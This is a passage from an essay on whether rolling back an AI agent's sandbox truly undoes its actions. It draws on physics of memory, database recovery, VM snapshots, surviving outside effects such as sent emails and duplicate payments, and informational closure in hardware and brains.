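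The critic of sandboxes has a better reply: a pause does not return an organism to an earlier state. A worm that freezes on Monday and thaws on Friday continues from Monday's condition. If it then feeds and grows for a week, no biologist can restore it to the condition it was in when it thawed. An operator can restore an agent to an earlier state, and can do so repeatedly from the same snapshot. Cryptobiosis does not remove that difference. But the critic is now relying on the agent's ability to return to an earlier state, and no longer on the argument from continuous time.

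### Must a computer's memory follow the arrow of time?

People tell the past from the future partly by what they remember, so restoring a memory to an earlier state might seem to reverse something about time itself. Physicists call the direction from events we remember to events we can't yet remember the psychological arrow of time. The thermodynamic arrow is the direction in which total entropy increases. The two arrows point the same way in everyday life, and physicists disagree about why.

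Stephen Hawking argued that recording something in a computer's memory increases total entropy, so computers remember in the direction in which entropy increases. Maroney (2007) quotes this claim in *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?*. If entropy were decreasing, Hawking thought, computers' memories would work backwards. The usual support for this is Landauer's argument that a memory with limited space must clear old records to make room for new ones, and clearing a random bit gives off heat. In reverse, heat would gather from the room and put a random bit back in the memory, which the second law rules out for all practical purposes. *The Physics of 'Now'* makes a similar argument about a robot that processes information irreversibly.

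On Hawking's view, the rollback at 10:20 is another event that follows the thermodynamic arrow. The memory returns to its 10:00 contents, but total entropy is higher than before. However, this has a gap as a general argument about resets, because there is no minimum amount of heat that a reset must release if it destroys only recomputable data.

Maroney rejects Hawking's argument altogether and concludes that any computation possible while entropy increases is also possible while it decreases. Resetting a bit turns both 0 and 1 into 0, so a film of many resets played backwards shows 0s that sometimes stay 0 and sometimes become 1. This seems to support Hawking, because a process whose starting value doesn't determine the result isn't a computation in the ordinary sense. But an engineer in our universe could build a machine that turns 0s into random bits with the right probabilities. A film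 of that machine played backwards shows every bit ending as 0, which is a reset in a world where entropy decreases. Maroney applies the same method to every step of a program.

The Landauer bound doesn't prevent this, because its derivation builds in the thermodynamic arrow by assuming that the memory and its surroundings have no hidden correlations at the start. In a universe with decreasing entropy, the corresponding assumption applies at the end, and the same mathematics makes kT ln 2 the most heat that resetting a random bit can release, rather than the least. Using the bound to explain why memory follows the thermodynamic arrow therefore assumes part of what needs explaining.

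According to Maroney, the direction of time shows up in how a system gets from one state to another. A film of an ice cube melting in a glass shows which way time is going, but separate photographs of the ice and the water don't show which came first, because a freezer can turn the water into ice. Likewise, if A is the software state at 10:00 and B is the state just before the rollback, the machine goes through A, B, A, which is the same in both directions. To tell which way time was going, an observer would have to look at the hardware, for instance at heat flowing from the chip into the room.

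Maroney's conclusion could help critics of machine consciousness. He argues that if the psychological arrow of time must agree with the thermodynamic one, information processing can't be the reason. The reason might be the chemistry of living things, which stay far from equilibrium because energy flows through them. At least one aspect of conscious experience would then depend on something other than a computer's logical states. But he also leaves open the possibility that the psychological arrow comes from information processing and is independent of thermodynamics.

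### Memories that need no heat

Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, think the two arrows must agree even for a memory that never gives off heat. They imagine a sealed box with two chambers, one of which starts with most of the particles. A small turnstile in the gap between them moves one position forward when a particle crosses from left to right and one position back when a particle crosses the other way. Its current position minus its starting position is the net number of crossings so far. Because all the motions are reversible, one could also subtract the current position from the final one and call the result a memory of future crossings.

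Mlodinow and Brun rule out the second reading by requiring that a memory be able to record more than one thing. The turnstile would still have counted the crossings correctly if the particles had been nudged slightly at the start. But if they are nudged at the end and their motion is traced backwards, they almost certainly spread out in that direction too instead of returning to the crowded chamber, and the count no longer matches. The "memory of the future" works only for one exact arrangement of particles, so it doesn't meet the requirement.

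They add that a memory need not start blank. Suppose four bits hold 0110 and the input is 1010. The machine flips each stored bit wherever the input has a 1, which gives 1100. Anyone who knows that the memory started at 0110 can recover the input by checking which bits changed. Recording the input erases nothing, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must release.

Suppose the turnstile had counted 30 net crossings by 10:00 and 50 by 10:20, and somebody then set it back to 30. It again gives the right count for 10:00, but the particles stay where they are. After five more net crossings, it will read 35 when the true total is 55. In the same way, the agent's restored memory is a good record of events before 10:00 but has no connection with the next twenty minutes. By Mlodinow and Brun's standard, it is still a memory of the past.

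*Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (2024) objects that one of their conditions builds the thermodynamic arrow into the definition of memory, so they overlook memories that work in both directions. Its main example is computer memory, where someone who knows which program is running can use the contents of one part to work out what another part held earlier or will hold later. A snapshot can likewise be informative about the future. If the restored agent is deterministic and receives the same inputs as before, the 10:00 snapshot determines everything it will do in the next twenty minutes.

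Other records work only if they started in a known condition, which the paper calls a ready state. Footprints on a beach are informative because the tide had smoothed the sand, and that smoothing increased the total entropy of the beach and the waves. The paper says that wiping a flash drive also increases total entropy. It suggests that human memory probably depends on a ready state too, though it concedes that nobody knows in detail how brains store information.

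A rollback can help date later changes. If an operator knows that the machine matched the snapshot at 10:20 and compares its files with the snapshot at 10:25, any difference must have arisen in those five minutes. The reset destroys one record and prepares the machine to keep another. *The arrow of time and the nature of spacetime* (2013) treats the loss of the first record as showing a direction in time, because that record existed earlier and doesn't exist later. But the new record exists later and not earlier, so the presence or absence of a record can't show the direction of time by itself.

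The wider debate about the arrow of time is still open. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (2024) derives both the thermodynamic arrow and the arrow of records from the direction of cause and effect, in a simplified reversible model. In *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (2025), Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst argue that standard reasoning about the universe's entropy relies on an arbitrary choice of a single moment from which to calculate.

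After a rollback, an agent can appear to remember the future. Suppose a supervising program outside the virtual machine writes a note at 10:19 listing which of the agent's attempts failed, then gives it to the agent after the rollback. If the agent's clock now reads 10:00, the note appears to have been written nineteen minutes in the future. Clocks outside the machine show that it was written in the past. It survived the rollback because the supervising program kept it outside the recovery boundary.

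## Logs, traces and outside effects that survive a rollback

The supervising program's note is an ordinary text file, so it is part of the software state, as are logs and delivered emails. When these survive a rollback, along with physical effects such as heat, wear and lost time, the software itself has not fully returned to its earlier state, even if engineers call the rollback complete.

### How a database undoes a change

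Databases have been able to undo changes for decades. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a method developed at IBM for undoing transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that must all take effect or not at all, such as subtracting money from one account and adding it to another. If the program fails partway through, the database has to undo the changes already made.

Before the database overwrites stored data, it writes a log entry containing the information needed to undo the change. The entry can hold the old and new values or an operation such as "add 5". To undo the change, the database makes the opposite change and adds another entry, called a compensation log record, while keeping the original entry in the log.

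In an example from the ARIES paper, a transaction makes three changes, undoes two of them and then makes two more. The table shows this sequence applied to a single number that starts at 10. Entries 3′ and 2′ are the compensation records for entries 3 and 2.

| Action | Log entry | Number stored | Entries in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 10 | 0 |
| Add 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Add 2 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
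| Subtract 4 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Undo the subtraction | 3′ | 17 | 4 |
| Undo the addition of 2 | 2′ | 15 | 5 |
| Add 1 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Add 6 | 5 | 22 | 7 |

After entry 2′, the number is 15, as it was after entry 1, but the log has five entries instead of one. The memory cell that counted its own writes behaved the same way, but the log's count is in a file that other programs can read.

The extra entries are there in case the computer crashes during the undo. If the power fails just after the database has written entry 3′, the database can follow that entry's pointer to entry 2 after the restart and undo entry 2 next. Without the pointer, it might add 4 a second time and arrive at 21. Mohan and colleagues report that several commercial systems of the time could undo the same change more than once, or undo an undo, and that this caused severe problems for customers.

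A database can undo a change without retracing the original steps. For example, one transaction might insert an item on page 10 of an index, and another might move it to page 20 before the insertion is final. To undo the insertion, the database looks for the item, finds it on page 20 and deletes it there. The item is gone, but the index may not have the same layout as before.

After a rollback, querying the database reveals no sign of the undone changes, but the log still contains both the changes and their reversal. The log is also software, and it isn't necessarily permanent, because administrators can discard old entries once they have made backups that don't depend on them.

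### Discarded versions that stay on the disk

Programmers use Git to keep successive versions of their files, called commits. A "hard reset" returns the files to an earlier commit and abandons the later ones. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows how to recover abandoned commits using Git's log of the commits that each branch has pointed to. According to Hamano's *git reflog*, entries in this log last for 90 days by default, or 30 days if the current version no longer leads back to them, so a programmer has about a month to reverse a reset.

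Replit, a service for building apps with the help of an AI agent, similarly lets users roll an app back and then "roll forward" to a later saved state. If they make new changes after rolling back, the later states remain as a separate branch of the app's history. By default, a rollback leaves the app's database unchanged, even though the saved state includes a copy of it, so the app can end up running older code with newer data.

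If the operator in the running example kept the 10:20 state in this way, the agent's twenty minutes of work would still exist, though out of use. Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2005), in *When Virtual is Harder than Real*, compare an ordinary computer's history to a straight line and a virtual machine's to a tree, because someone can return the virtual machine to any earlier point and start a new branch.

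Rollback can undo changes that users wanted to be permanent, which Garfinkel and Rosenblum see mainly as a security problem. It can bring back a removed virus or reopen a closed account. A program that deletes an encryption key may not get rid of it, because the software that runs the virtual machine has to store earlier states to restore them. Garfinkel and Rosenblum conclude that data in such a machine is never really "dead".

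### Worn cells and leftover data

Software can read some of the traces left in hardware. Solid-state drives store data in flash memory, whose cells wear slightly each time the drive erases and rewrites them. If a one-terabyte drive lasts for 1,000 complete rewrites, writing the agent's gigabyte uses up about a millionth of the drive's life, and the rollback doesn't restore it. Many drives keep a running estimate of their wear, which the host computer's operating system can read.

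Processors roll back their own work too, often millions of times a second. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and begins to execute them. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its earlier values. But data it fetched for the abandoned work can remain in its cache, a small, fast memory, so a program that later reads the same data gets it slightly sooner.

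A program that measures its own speed precisely enough can sometimes detect that the abandoned instructions ran, even though they never did according to the processor's official description. In January 2018, security researchers published a family of flaws called Spectre, in which such timing differences can expose data that a program has no permission to read.

### Restored copies that repeat "random" numbers

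A rollback can also cause trouble by restoring too much. Cloud companies often start many virtual machines from one snapshot because this is faster than starting each from scratch. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that the shared snapshot must not change, so that every machine starts in the same state. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes what goes wrong when the machines need to differ.

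Programs usually get "random" numbers from a generator, which computes each number from a stored state. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. If a snapshot contains the 7, the generator produces the same four numbers after every restore, whether on one machine or several.

Real random number generators are much harder to predict, but they also repeat their output after a restore unless they receive new random input. Two machines may then give the same identification number to different records, causing a database to confuse the records. Computers that wait a random time before retrying an overloaded server will all wait equally long and overload it again.

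The worst consequences of a rollback are in encryption, where some common methods are secure only if the sender never uses the same number twice with the same key. A US standard quoted by Brooker and colleagues limits the probability of a repeat to 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion. Giving the operating system new random input isn't enough to prevent repeats, because many programs keep their own random number generators in memory.

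Brooker and colleagues at Amazon Web Services compare several remedies. One lets a program mark parts of its memory for the operating system to wipe before a snapshot. After the restore, the random number generator detects that its state is all zeros and fetches new random input. Another remedy is a generation number, supplied from outside the virtual machine, that changes when the machine is restored. Microsoft's version also changes when the machine is copied, but not when it is paused and resumed.

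A generation number lets restored software detect whether it was rolled back or only paused. Engineers who add one deliberately make the rollback incomplete, because a complete rollback would be unsafe.

Brooker and colleagues also say that a restored virtual machine is, for practical purposes, the same machine as before if nobody can ever make a second copy from the snapshot. Nothing inside the machine can show whether this condition holds, because it depends on what other people do with the snapshot file.

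### Why restoring the sender doesn't recall the email

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) defines a consistent state for a group of computers that exchange messages. If one computer's state shows that it has received a message, the sender's state must show that it sent the message. A message can be recorded as sent but not yet received, because it may still be on its way.

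The rollback at 10:20 breaks this rule because the recipient's inbox contains an email that the agent's machine has no record of sending. No correct run without a rollback could have produced this combination.

If both computers belonged to the same system, the operator could restore consistency by rolling back the recipient's computer too. But that computer may have sent other messages, and the computers that received them would also have to be rolled back. In the worst case, this continues until every computer has returned to its initial state, which engineers call the domino effect. They can prevent it by coordinating when the computers take their snapshots.

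Elnozahy and colleagues treat everything outside the system as an "outside world" that can't roll back with it. Rolling back the system doesn't erase a character that a printer has printed or return money that a cash machine has paid out. So before the system sends a message to the outside world, it has to ensure that it can recover the state from which it sent the message, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem, and solving it can delay the message while the system saves a snapshot or a log.

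The operator of an agent has a harder problem. Elnozahy and colleagues address crashes, after which everyone wants the system to return to a state that includes the sent message. The operator at 10:20 wants to discard the agent's work, so the email would have to wait until the operator had decided to keep that work. An email can often wait, but the login couldn't, because the agent needed the website's reply to choose its next step. If all its messages had to wait, an agent could not have a back-and-forth exchange with anything outside its sandbox.

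Borrill (2026) argues in *The Semantic Arrow of Time Part I* that the direction of time in computing is "semantic, not thermodynamic". In Borrill's account, an exchange between computers is reversible until the participants commit to it, however much heat they have already given off. The email fits this account well, because the agent could have deleted the draft before sending it without affecting the recipient.

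Borrill goes further and attributes irreversibility in computing to design choices rather than laws of nature. This is less convincing when people are involved, because no change to mail servers would make a recipient forget an email she has read. Garfinkel and Rosenblum make the same point about attackers, whose memory doesn't roll back with the machine. If a password leaks at 10:05 and the machine is then restored to its 10:00 state, whoever saw the password still knows it.

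### Compensation and reversal

An effect that cannot be reversed may still be compensated for. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed this in *SAGAS* for database transactions that run long enough to hold up other users. A saga splits a long transaction into several short ones. If the saga cannot finish, the database runs compensating transactions to "amend a partial execution".

A travel program might book a flight and the last room in a hotel, then find that there are no rental cars and cancel both bookings. In the meantime, the hotel may have turned another guest away, and canceling the room doesn't undo that.

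Reversing an effect returns the affected thing to its earlier state, whereas compensating for it produces a new state that people accept as good enough. Whether an action reverses or compensates can depend on the level of description. If a shop refunds a $40 payment, the customer's balance returns to its earlier value, but the bank statement has two more lines than before the payment. When ARIES rolls back a transaction, it likewise restores the data but lengthens the log. An email asking the recipient to ignore an earlier one achieves less than a refund, because it restores neither her inbox nor what she knew.

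Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, give an example of a rollback that works as designed but doesn't undo an outside effect. An agent checks when three people are free, picks a time and sends them invitations. The copy of the calendars it used then turns out to be outdated. The system can return the agent to the point before it checked the calendars and let it try again, but the invitations have already gone out, and they may be for a time when the new check shows someone is busy.

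Yang and colleagues' system, DART, allows a partial rollback only if no later step has relied on the results that the rollback would discard. Otherwise, DART blocks it and repeats the whole task. This keeps the agent from continuing with contradictory records, but someone still has to cancel the invitations already sent.

### How often rolled-back agents go wrong

In August 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, measured how often such mismatches occur. Applied to the running example, their model describes the situation after a rollback as a combination of three parts:

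X = (s₁₀:₀₀, ρ, W₁₀:₂₀)

Here s₁₀:₀₀ is everything inside the recovery boundary, restored to its 10:00 state. ρ is the agent's other internal parts, in whatever state they are in, and W₁₀:₂₀ is the outside world at 10:20. Even if each part is valid on its own, the combination may never have existed before.

Wu and colleagues distinguish five types of failure:

- The snapshot leaves out something the agent needs. An agent records that it has checked a configuration file, and then the computer crashes. The rollback restores the record, but the file comes back from an old template that nobody has checked.
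- The restored parts come from different moments. An agent repairs a program and the tests pass. The rollback restores the program from before the repair and the agent's notes from after the tests.
- The restored state no longer fits the outside world. An agent has a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents, and one of them has since left.
- The agent repeats a step and gets a different result. A final check runs a random sample of tests, and the new sample misses a fault that the old one found.
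- The rollback removes the record of an outside effect. An agent creates an access key for a cloud service, forgets it in the rollback and creates another. The old key still works, and nobody is keeping track of it.

They tested five systems. LangGraph and CrewAI save an agent's messages and progress, Hermes and Cline mainly save the files it is working on, and E2B saves the whole virtual machine. The tasks came from 347 recorded runs on two sets of test problems, Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, which include programming, system administration, database queries and a simulated household. Each system performed every task, for a total of 1,735 executions.

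For each execution, Wu and colleagues chose a saved state at random, restored it with the system's own rollback function and compared the result with the original run. They repeated the later steps three times to look for diverging results. They counted a mismatch only if it affected something that could change the outcome of the task. The table shows how many of each system's 347 executions had each type of failure.

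| System | Missing internal state | Mismatched internal state | Outdated view of the outside world | Different result on replay | Unrecorded outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All, as a share of 1,735 | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

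Wu and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the systems save their states at different moments. Even so, the zeros for E2B support the view that sandboxes are restorable. When a snapshot covered the whole machine, the rollback never left out or mismatched any internal state that mattered to the task. The other systems failed because their recovery boundaries were too narrow or they restored different parts separately, and better engineering can fix both problems.

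Another explanation for the high rate of different results on replay is that language models normally choose their words partly at random, so an agent can start from the same state and act differently. In half of the E2B executions, replay gave a result that differed in a way that mattered. An operator who restores the 10:00 state therefore shouldn't expect to get the same 10:20 state again.

The 2.3% rate of unrecorded outside effects is weak evidence of how often agents cause them in ordinary use, because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few had lasting effects on an outside service. An agent that sends emails and makes payments all day would have many more opportunities to cause unrecorded effects.

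Wu and colleagues also searched the executions for phrases whose meaning depends on the context. They found 1,357, including 222 uses of "now", 178 of "current state" and 87 of "this environment". If the agent in the running example had noted at 10:00 that "the token is valid now", the rollback would restore the note unchanged, even though it is false at 10:20. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents write down the actual time instead.

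In a separate experiment, they tested whether an agent could avoid problems by recording each action before or after taking it. They built 96 short workflows in which an agent made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource such as an online account. The agent acted before recording the action in one version and recorded it before acting in the other. The researchers interrupted each workflow between the two steps and let the agent resume from its latest saved state.

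Acting first led to 90 failures, and recording first led to 93. After an interruption, an agent that acts first may have no record of a payment and make it again, while an agent that records first may skip a payment it never made. The failure rates are high because the researchers interrupted the agent at the worst moment. But the experiment shows that neither order prevents failures, so the agent needs help from the service at the other end.

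### Requests that change after a rollback

Many services already offer such help by letting the sender attach a unique reference number to each request. If the same number arrives twice, the service acts only once. This works for an ordinary program, which sends the same request again after a failure.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that using reference numbers to recognize repeated requests doesn't work well for agents. A restored agent writes its request again and may give it a new reference number, so the service treats it as new. Turning off random word choice doesn't solve the problem, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text a language model produces.

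In one experiment, an agent made payments through a simulated bank that could detect repeated reference numbers. When the agent went back to a saved state after paying, the bank paid twice in all 10 trials. In 10 trials without a rollback, it never paid twice. This was a small test with one language model, but Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or leftover actions in all of them. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

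After a rollback, the machine should produce new numbers for encryption but reuse the old reference number for a payment it has already made. The snapshot lacks the information needed to choose between a new number and the old one, because the choice depends on what happened outside the machine after the snapshot was taken.

Rollback also affects permissions. If an agent uses a single-use approval and then returns to an earlier state, the approval is in its memory again as if unused. In the experiments, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, but a service that kept a list of used approvals always refused it. The earlier use therefore still limited what the agent could do, even though the agent had no record of using the approval.

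Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and outside services and logs every irreversible action. After a rollback, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent repeated a request in different words, the program would return the recorded reply instead of repeating the action. If the request was different, such as a payment to another person, the program would block it until the agent explicitly started a new branch. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built this program, and they acknowledge that the language model could misclassify requests. Like ARIES, their proposal makes undo safer by keeping a record that the undo does not erase.

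### The sealed sandbox

The critic of sandboxes can answer that all these examples involve a connection to the outside. An operator could cut the virtual machine off from the network and put test copies of the mail server and the website inside it. A rollback would then empty the inbox and reset the website's records along with the agent's files. The E2B results suggest that it could restore all the internal state that matters to the agent's task.

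With this answer, the premise that nothing in a sandbox is irreversible still holds for software inside the boundary. But it no longer covers agents that send real emails or spend real money, so an argument based on it can't show that nothing is at stake for those agents.

Few sandboxes are sealed so completely that no information about a run survives a rollback. An operator usually rolls an agent back because an attempt has failed and the next one should be different, so the operator or a supervising program has to retain some information about the failed attempt. There would be little reason to run a sandbox from which nobody ever learned anything.

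The critic can reply that such memories belong to the operator, not the agent. An unwanted email may embarrass the operator, and a double payment may cost the user money, but neither threatens the agent's existence. The critic can also point to a mouse in a sealed cage. The mouse can't affect anything outside, but nobody can return it to its condition at 10:00, whereas sealing a sandbox makes the agent's whole situation restorable. Surviving logs and emails don't remove that difference.

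Logs that survive a rollback raise the question of whether they are part of the agent that uses them. Anyone who accepts, as extended-mind theories do, that a notebook can be part of a person's mind needs a reason to exclude a log that an agent consults after every rollback. If the log is part of the agent, a rollback that leaves the log unchanged restores only part of the agent.

The log may also give the agent a history in the enactivists' sense, because it can change what the agent is able to do. Restoring an agent to the same snapshot every day keeps its abilities fixed only if nothing from the days since the snapshot reaches it. If it receives a growing list of failed attempts each morning, it may solve problems in December that it couldn't solve in January. The operator could remove those abilities by deleting the list. But the operator would need outsiders' help to remove the email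 from the recipient's inbox or the login from the website's records, and the recipient might already have replied.

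## Does irreversibility in the hardware make a difference to the software?

A rollback leaves a computer a little older and more worn than at the snapshot, and perhaps hotter. If these changes never affect what the agent's software does next, a critic of sandboxes can treat them as irrelevant to the agent. If they do, the restored agent may behave differently even though every file is back in place. The memory cell that got stuck after its fifth write was a simple example. A general test is informational closure, the condition that lower-level detail adds nothing to predictions of a higher level.

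### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues, one of whom is Seth, give the test a mathematical form. Let X be the machine's physical state and Z = f(X) its software state. The software is informationally closed if

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". If the software is closed, someone who knows everything it has done so far can't predict its future any better by learning the machine's physical history. This must hold for predictions any number of steps ahead.

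For example, suppose a gas has 40 particles that hop at random between two chambers, and 30 of them are in the left one. If each particle is equally likely to move next, the chance that the next one comes from the left is 30/40, whichever 30 particles are there. The number on the left is therefore closed, and tracking individual particles would not improve predictions of it.

Causal closure concerns what makes a difference to the software's future. Rosas and colleagues group together all possible pasts that lead to the same predictions. The groups and the probabilities of moving between them form a "machine", the simplest model that predicts as well as possible. Such a machine can be built for the software from its own past or from the physical past. If the two machines have matching states, the software is causally closed, and its future can be controlled by setting software variables alone.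 Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure always occur together. They add that the result is only a best guess about causes if the physical description leaves something out.

Software is computationally closed if one can get its machine by merging states of the machine for the whole physical process. When the software state depends only on the current physical state, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but not vice versa.

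### A memory cell that leaks

Suppose a program stores one bit in a memory cell and reads it every second. The cell is equally likely to be cool or hot each second, whatever its temperature was before. The software state includes the bit but not the temperature. In one version of the cell, the bit flips by mistake 10% of the time at either temperature. In the other, it never flips when the cell is cool and flips 20% of the time when it is hot.

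| Current bit | Temperature | Chance that the next bit is 1, closed cell | Chance that the next bit is 1, leaking cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cool | 10% | 0% |
| 0 | hot | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | cool | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | hot | 90% | 80% |

The first cell is closed even though it makes mistakes, because knowing the temperature doesn't help predict them. Rosas and colleagues derive the same rule from a system with three states, a, b and c. If a and b count as the same software state, the software is closed only if both have the same chance of leading to c. In the cell, a cool 0 and a hot 0 must have the same chance of becoming a 1.

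The size of the leak follows from the uncertainty of an event with probability p, which is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Someone who knows only the bit's past expects an error 10% of the time in either cell, which leaves H(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next reading. In the closed cell, learning the temperature doesn't change this. In the leaking cell, once the temperature is known, no uncertainty remains when the cell is cool and H(0.2) = 0.722 bits remain when it is hot, or 0.361 bits on average. The temperature therefore gives 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.108 bits of additional information about the next reading.

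Both cells make errors at the same average rate and without any pattern. Nobody could tell from the bits alone which cell was closed, so testing for closure requires measuring the hardware.

The leaking cell is still computationally closed. Its physical machine has four states, one for each row of the table. Merging the rows that share a bit gives two states with a 10% chance of error, which is the best model anyone can build from the bits alone. But the 10% figure doesn't hold if the cell is known to start out hot, because the chance of an error in the first second is then 20%.

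Now suppose that temperature changes slowly, so a hot cell stays hot for several minutes. At 10:00 the cell is cool and holds a 0. Twenty minutes of work heat it up, and the rollback at 10:20 restores the 0 but not the temperature. In the closed cell, the restored bit is as likely to flip as the original was. In the leaking cell, its chance of flipping in the next second has risen from zero to 20%. The leaking cell's software state is the same as at 10:00, but its physical state is different, and that changes which software states are likely to follow. The rollback has worked by the usual engineering standard, but heat from the discarded work can still affect what happens next.

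### Faults, heat and timing in computers

Engineers design computers to be closed, but some malfunction, and in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth limits the guarantee of closure to conventional computers that are working properly.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports fault rates from Google's data centres. About 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms.

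Two runs can start from the same software state and diverge because of physical conditions that the software doesn't record. A faulty chip doesn't necessarily fail every time it runs the same program, because its internal state, voltage, frequency and temperature vary. Known faulty processors produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. For faulty AI chips running training jobs, the median was about one every 45 days. Some chips also develop faults after months of normal use, so an operator could restore an old snapshot on a chip that has since become faulty.

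Only some hardware errors breach closure. If a cosmic ray flips a bit and no one could have predicted it from the machine's past, the physical history adds no information. But errors from a defective chip recur, so someone who knows about the defect can expect more of them.

For a single agent, the breach is tiny. If one processor in 1,000 is faulty and each faulty one makes an error every 51 days, the chance of a wrong output during the twenty minutes of the running example is about one in 3.7 million. Knowing everything about the processor could then provide at most about six millionths of a bit about whether an error will occur, compared with 0.108 bits for each reading of the leaking cell. This estimate is rough because it applies a median from test programs to ordinary work.

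Errors are much more common when thousands of chips work together. At Google's rates, a job on 16,384 AI chips would include about 16 faulty ones and produce a wrong output roughly every three days. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), Meta expects silent corruption every one to two weeks in large training runs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 chips. When a job stops, the operator can at least see that something is wrong and go back to the last snapshot, which repairs the effects of a hardware fault on the software.

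Silent errors are harder to catch. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a data-centre graphics chip. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinities or NaN ("not a number") values, so most looked like ordinary numbers. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events affected only one bit, so an error-correcting code that repairs only single-bit errors would not be enough.

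Heat can also affect an agent without making any calculation wrong, because processors slow down when they get too hot. Suppose an agent runs tests that normally take 100 seconds and have a time limit of 120. If earlier work has heated the processor and cut its speed by a quarter, the tests take 133 seconds and the agent receives a failure message. It may then spend its next steps looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

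Small timing differences can matter even without a time limit. If a computer that keeps only four digits added 0.4 to 1,000, it would round the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would make no difference. If it added the two 0.4s together first, it would get 1,001. Real computers keep more digits but still round, so when a program adds partial results in the order they arrive, its answer can depend on which part of the chip finished first. In a language model, a slight numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the text that follows may then differ too.

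Engineers can remove some of these leaks by fixing the order of the additions. They can also widen the description of the software state. For example, the leaking memory cell becomes closed if the state includes the temperature as well as the bit.

### Spikes that protect the cell

Seth's argument about brains starts from what physicists call the separation of scales. Engineers can build bridges without knowing quantum mechanics, and programmers can write software without worrying about transistors. Seth thinks it would be a mistake to assume that living systems work this way. As they evolved, their functions came to depend on one another and on details of the body that may look arbitrary. Seth calls this "generative entrenchment" and draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao's account of how it constrains what could replace a brain's parts.

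His clearest example is the 2023 finding by Chintaluri and Vogels that some of a neuron's spikes, the electrical signals it sends, also protect it from damaging chemicals. Suppose two neurons have fired in the same pattern and are receiving the same inputs, but one has accumulated more of these chemicals. If that neuron is more likely to fire next, its chemistry helps predict its firing in a way that the record of spikes can't, so the level of spikes isn't closed.

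The example suits the enactivist because the same event changes the signal and helps keep the cell alive, whereas an error in a faulty chip does nothing to maintain the chip.

Seth also cites Cao's example of nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signalling chemical. It passes freely through cell membranes, so it can spread to cells not directly connected to its source. An artificial replacement for a neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

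These examples suggest that spikes alone are not a closed level, but some other level above the detailed chemistry may still be. Adding temperature closes the description of the leaking memory cell. Adding a stress level for each neuron and the concentration of nitric oxide in each small region might do the same for a description of the brain. That description would be far larger than a record of spikes but still much simpler than a list of every molecule.

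Rosas and colleagues also give a reason to expect closed levels in living things. An organism survives by acting on itself and its surroundings, and some actions are more feasible than others. Changing the momentum of one particular molecule in a glass of water is almost impossible, but warming the whole glass is easy. A closed level can be controlled with coarse actions like warming the glass. Rosas and colleagues add that theoretical biologists have often considered causal closure necessary for living systems to survive. Evolution may therefore have favoured some closed levels without an engineer to design them.

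Rosas and colleagues also find a closed level in the Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain might store memories. Its neurons switch on and off, and the connections between them store several patterns. A neuron's chance of switching on depends only on how closely the activity of the whole network matches each stored pattern. In a network with a thousand neurons and five patterns, the five numbers measuring these matches can be predicted from their current values as accurately as from a complete list of which neurons are on. But the model has no metabolism, so it can't settle whether predicting a real brain's signals also requires knowing its chemistry. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to apply to data from large systems, and Seth suggests that such measures may help determine whether brains have a closed level.

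### Computation that dies with its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea of mortal computation in 2022. He described a learning method for hardware whose connections and electrical behaviour vary from one device to the next in unknown ways. The settings it found would exploit the quirks of one device and be useless on another. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes Hinton's conclusion that such a computation "dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because people can run the same program on another machine.

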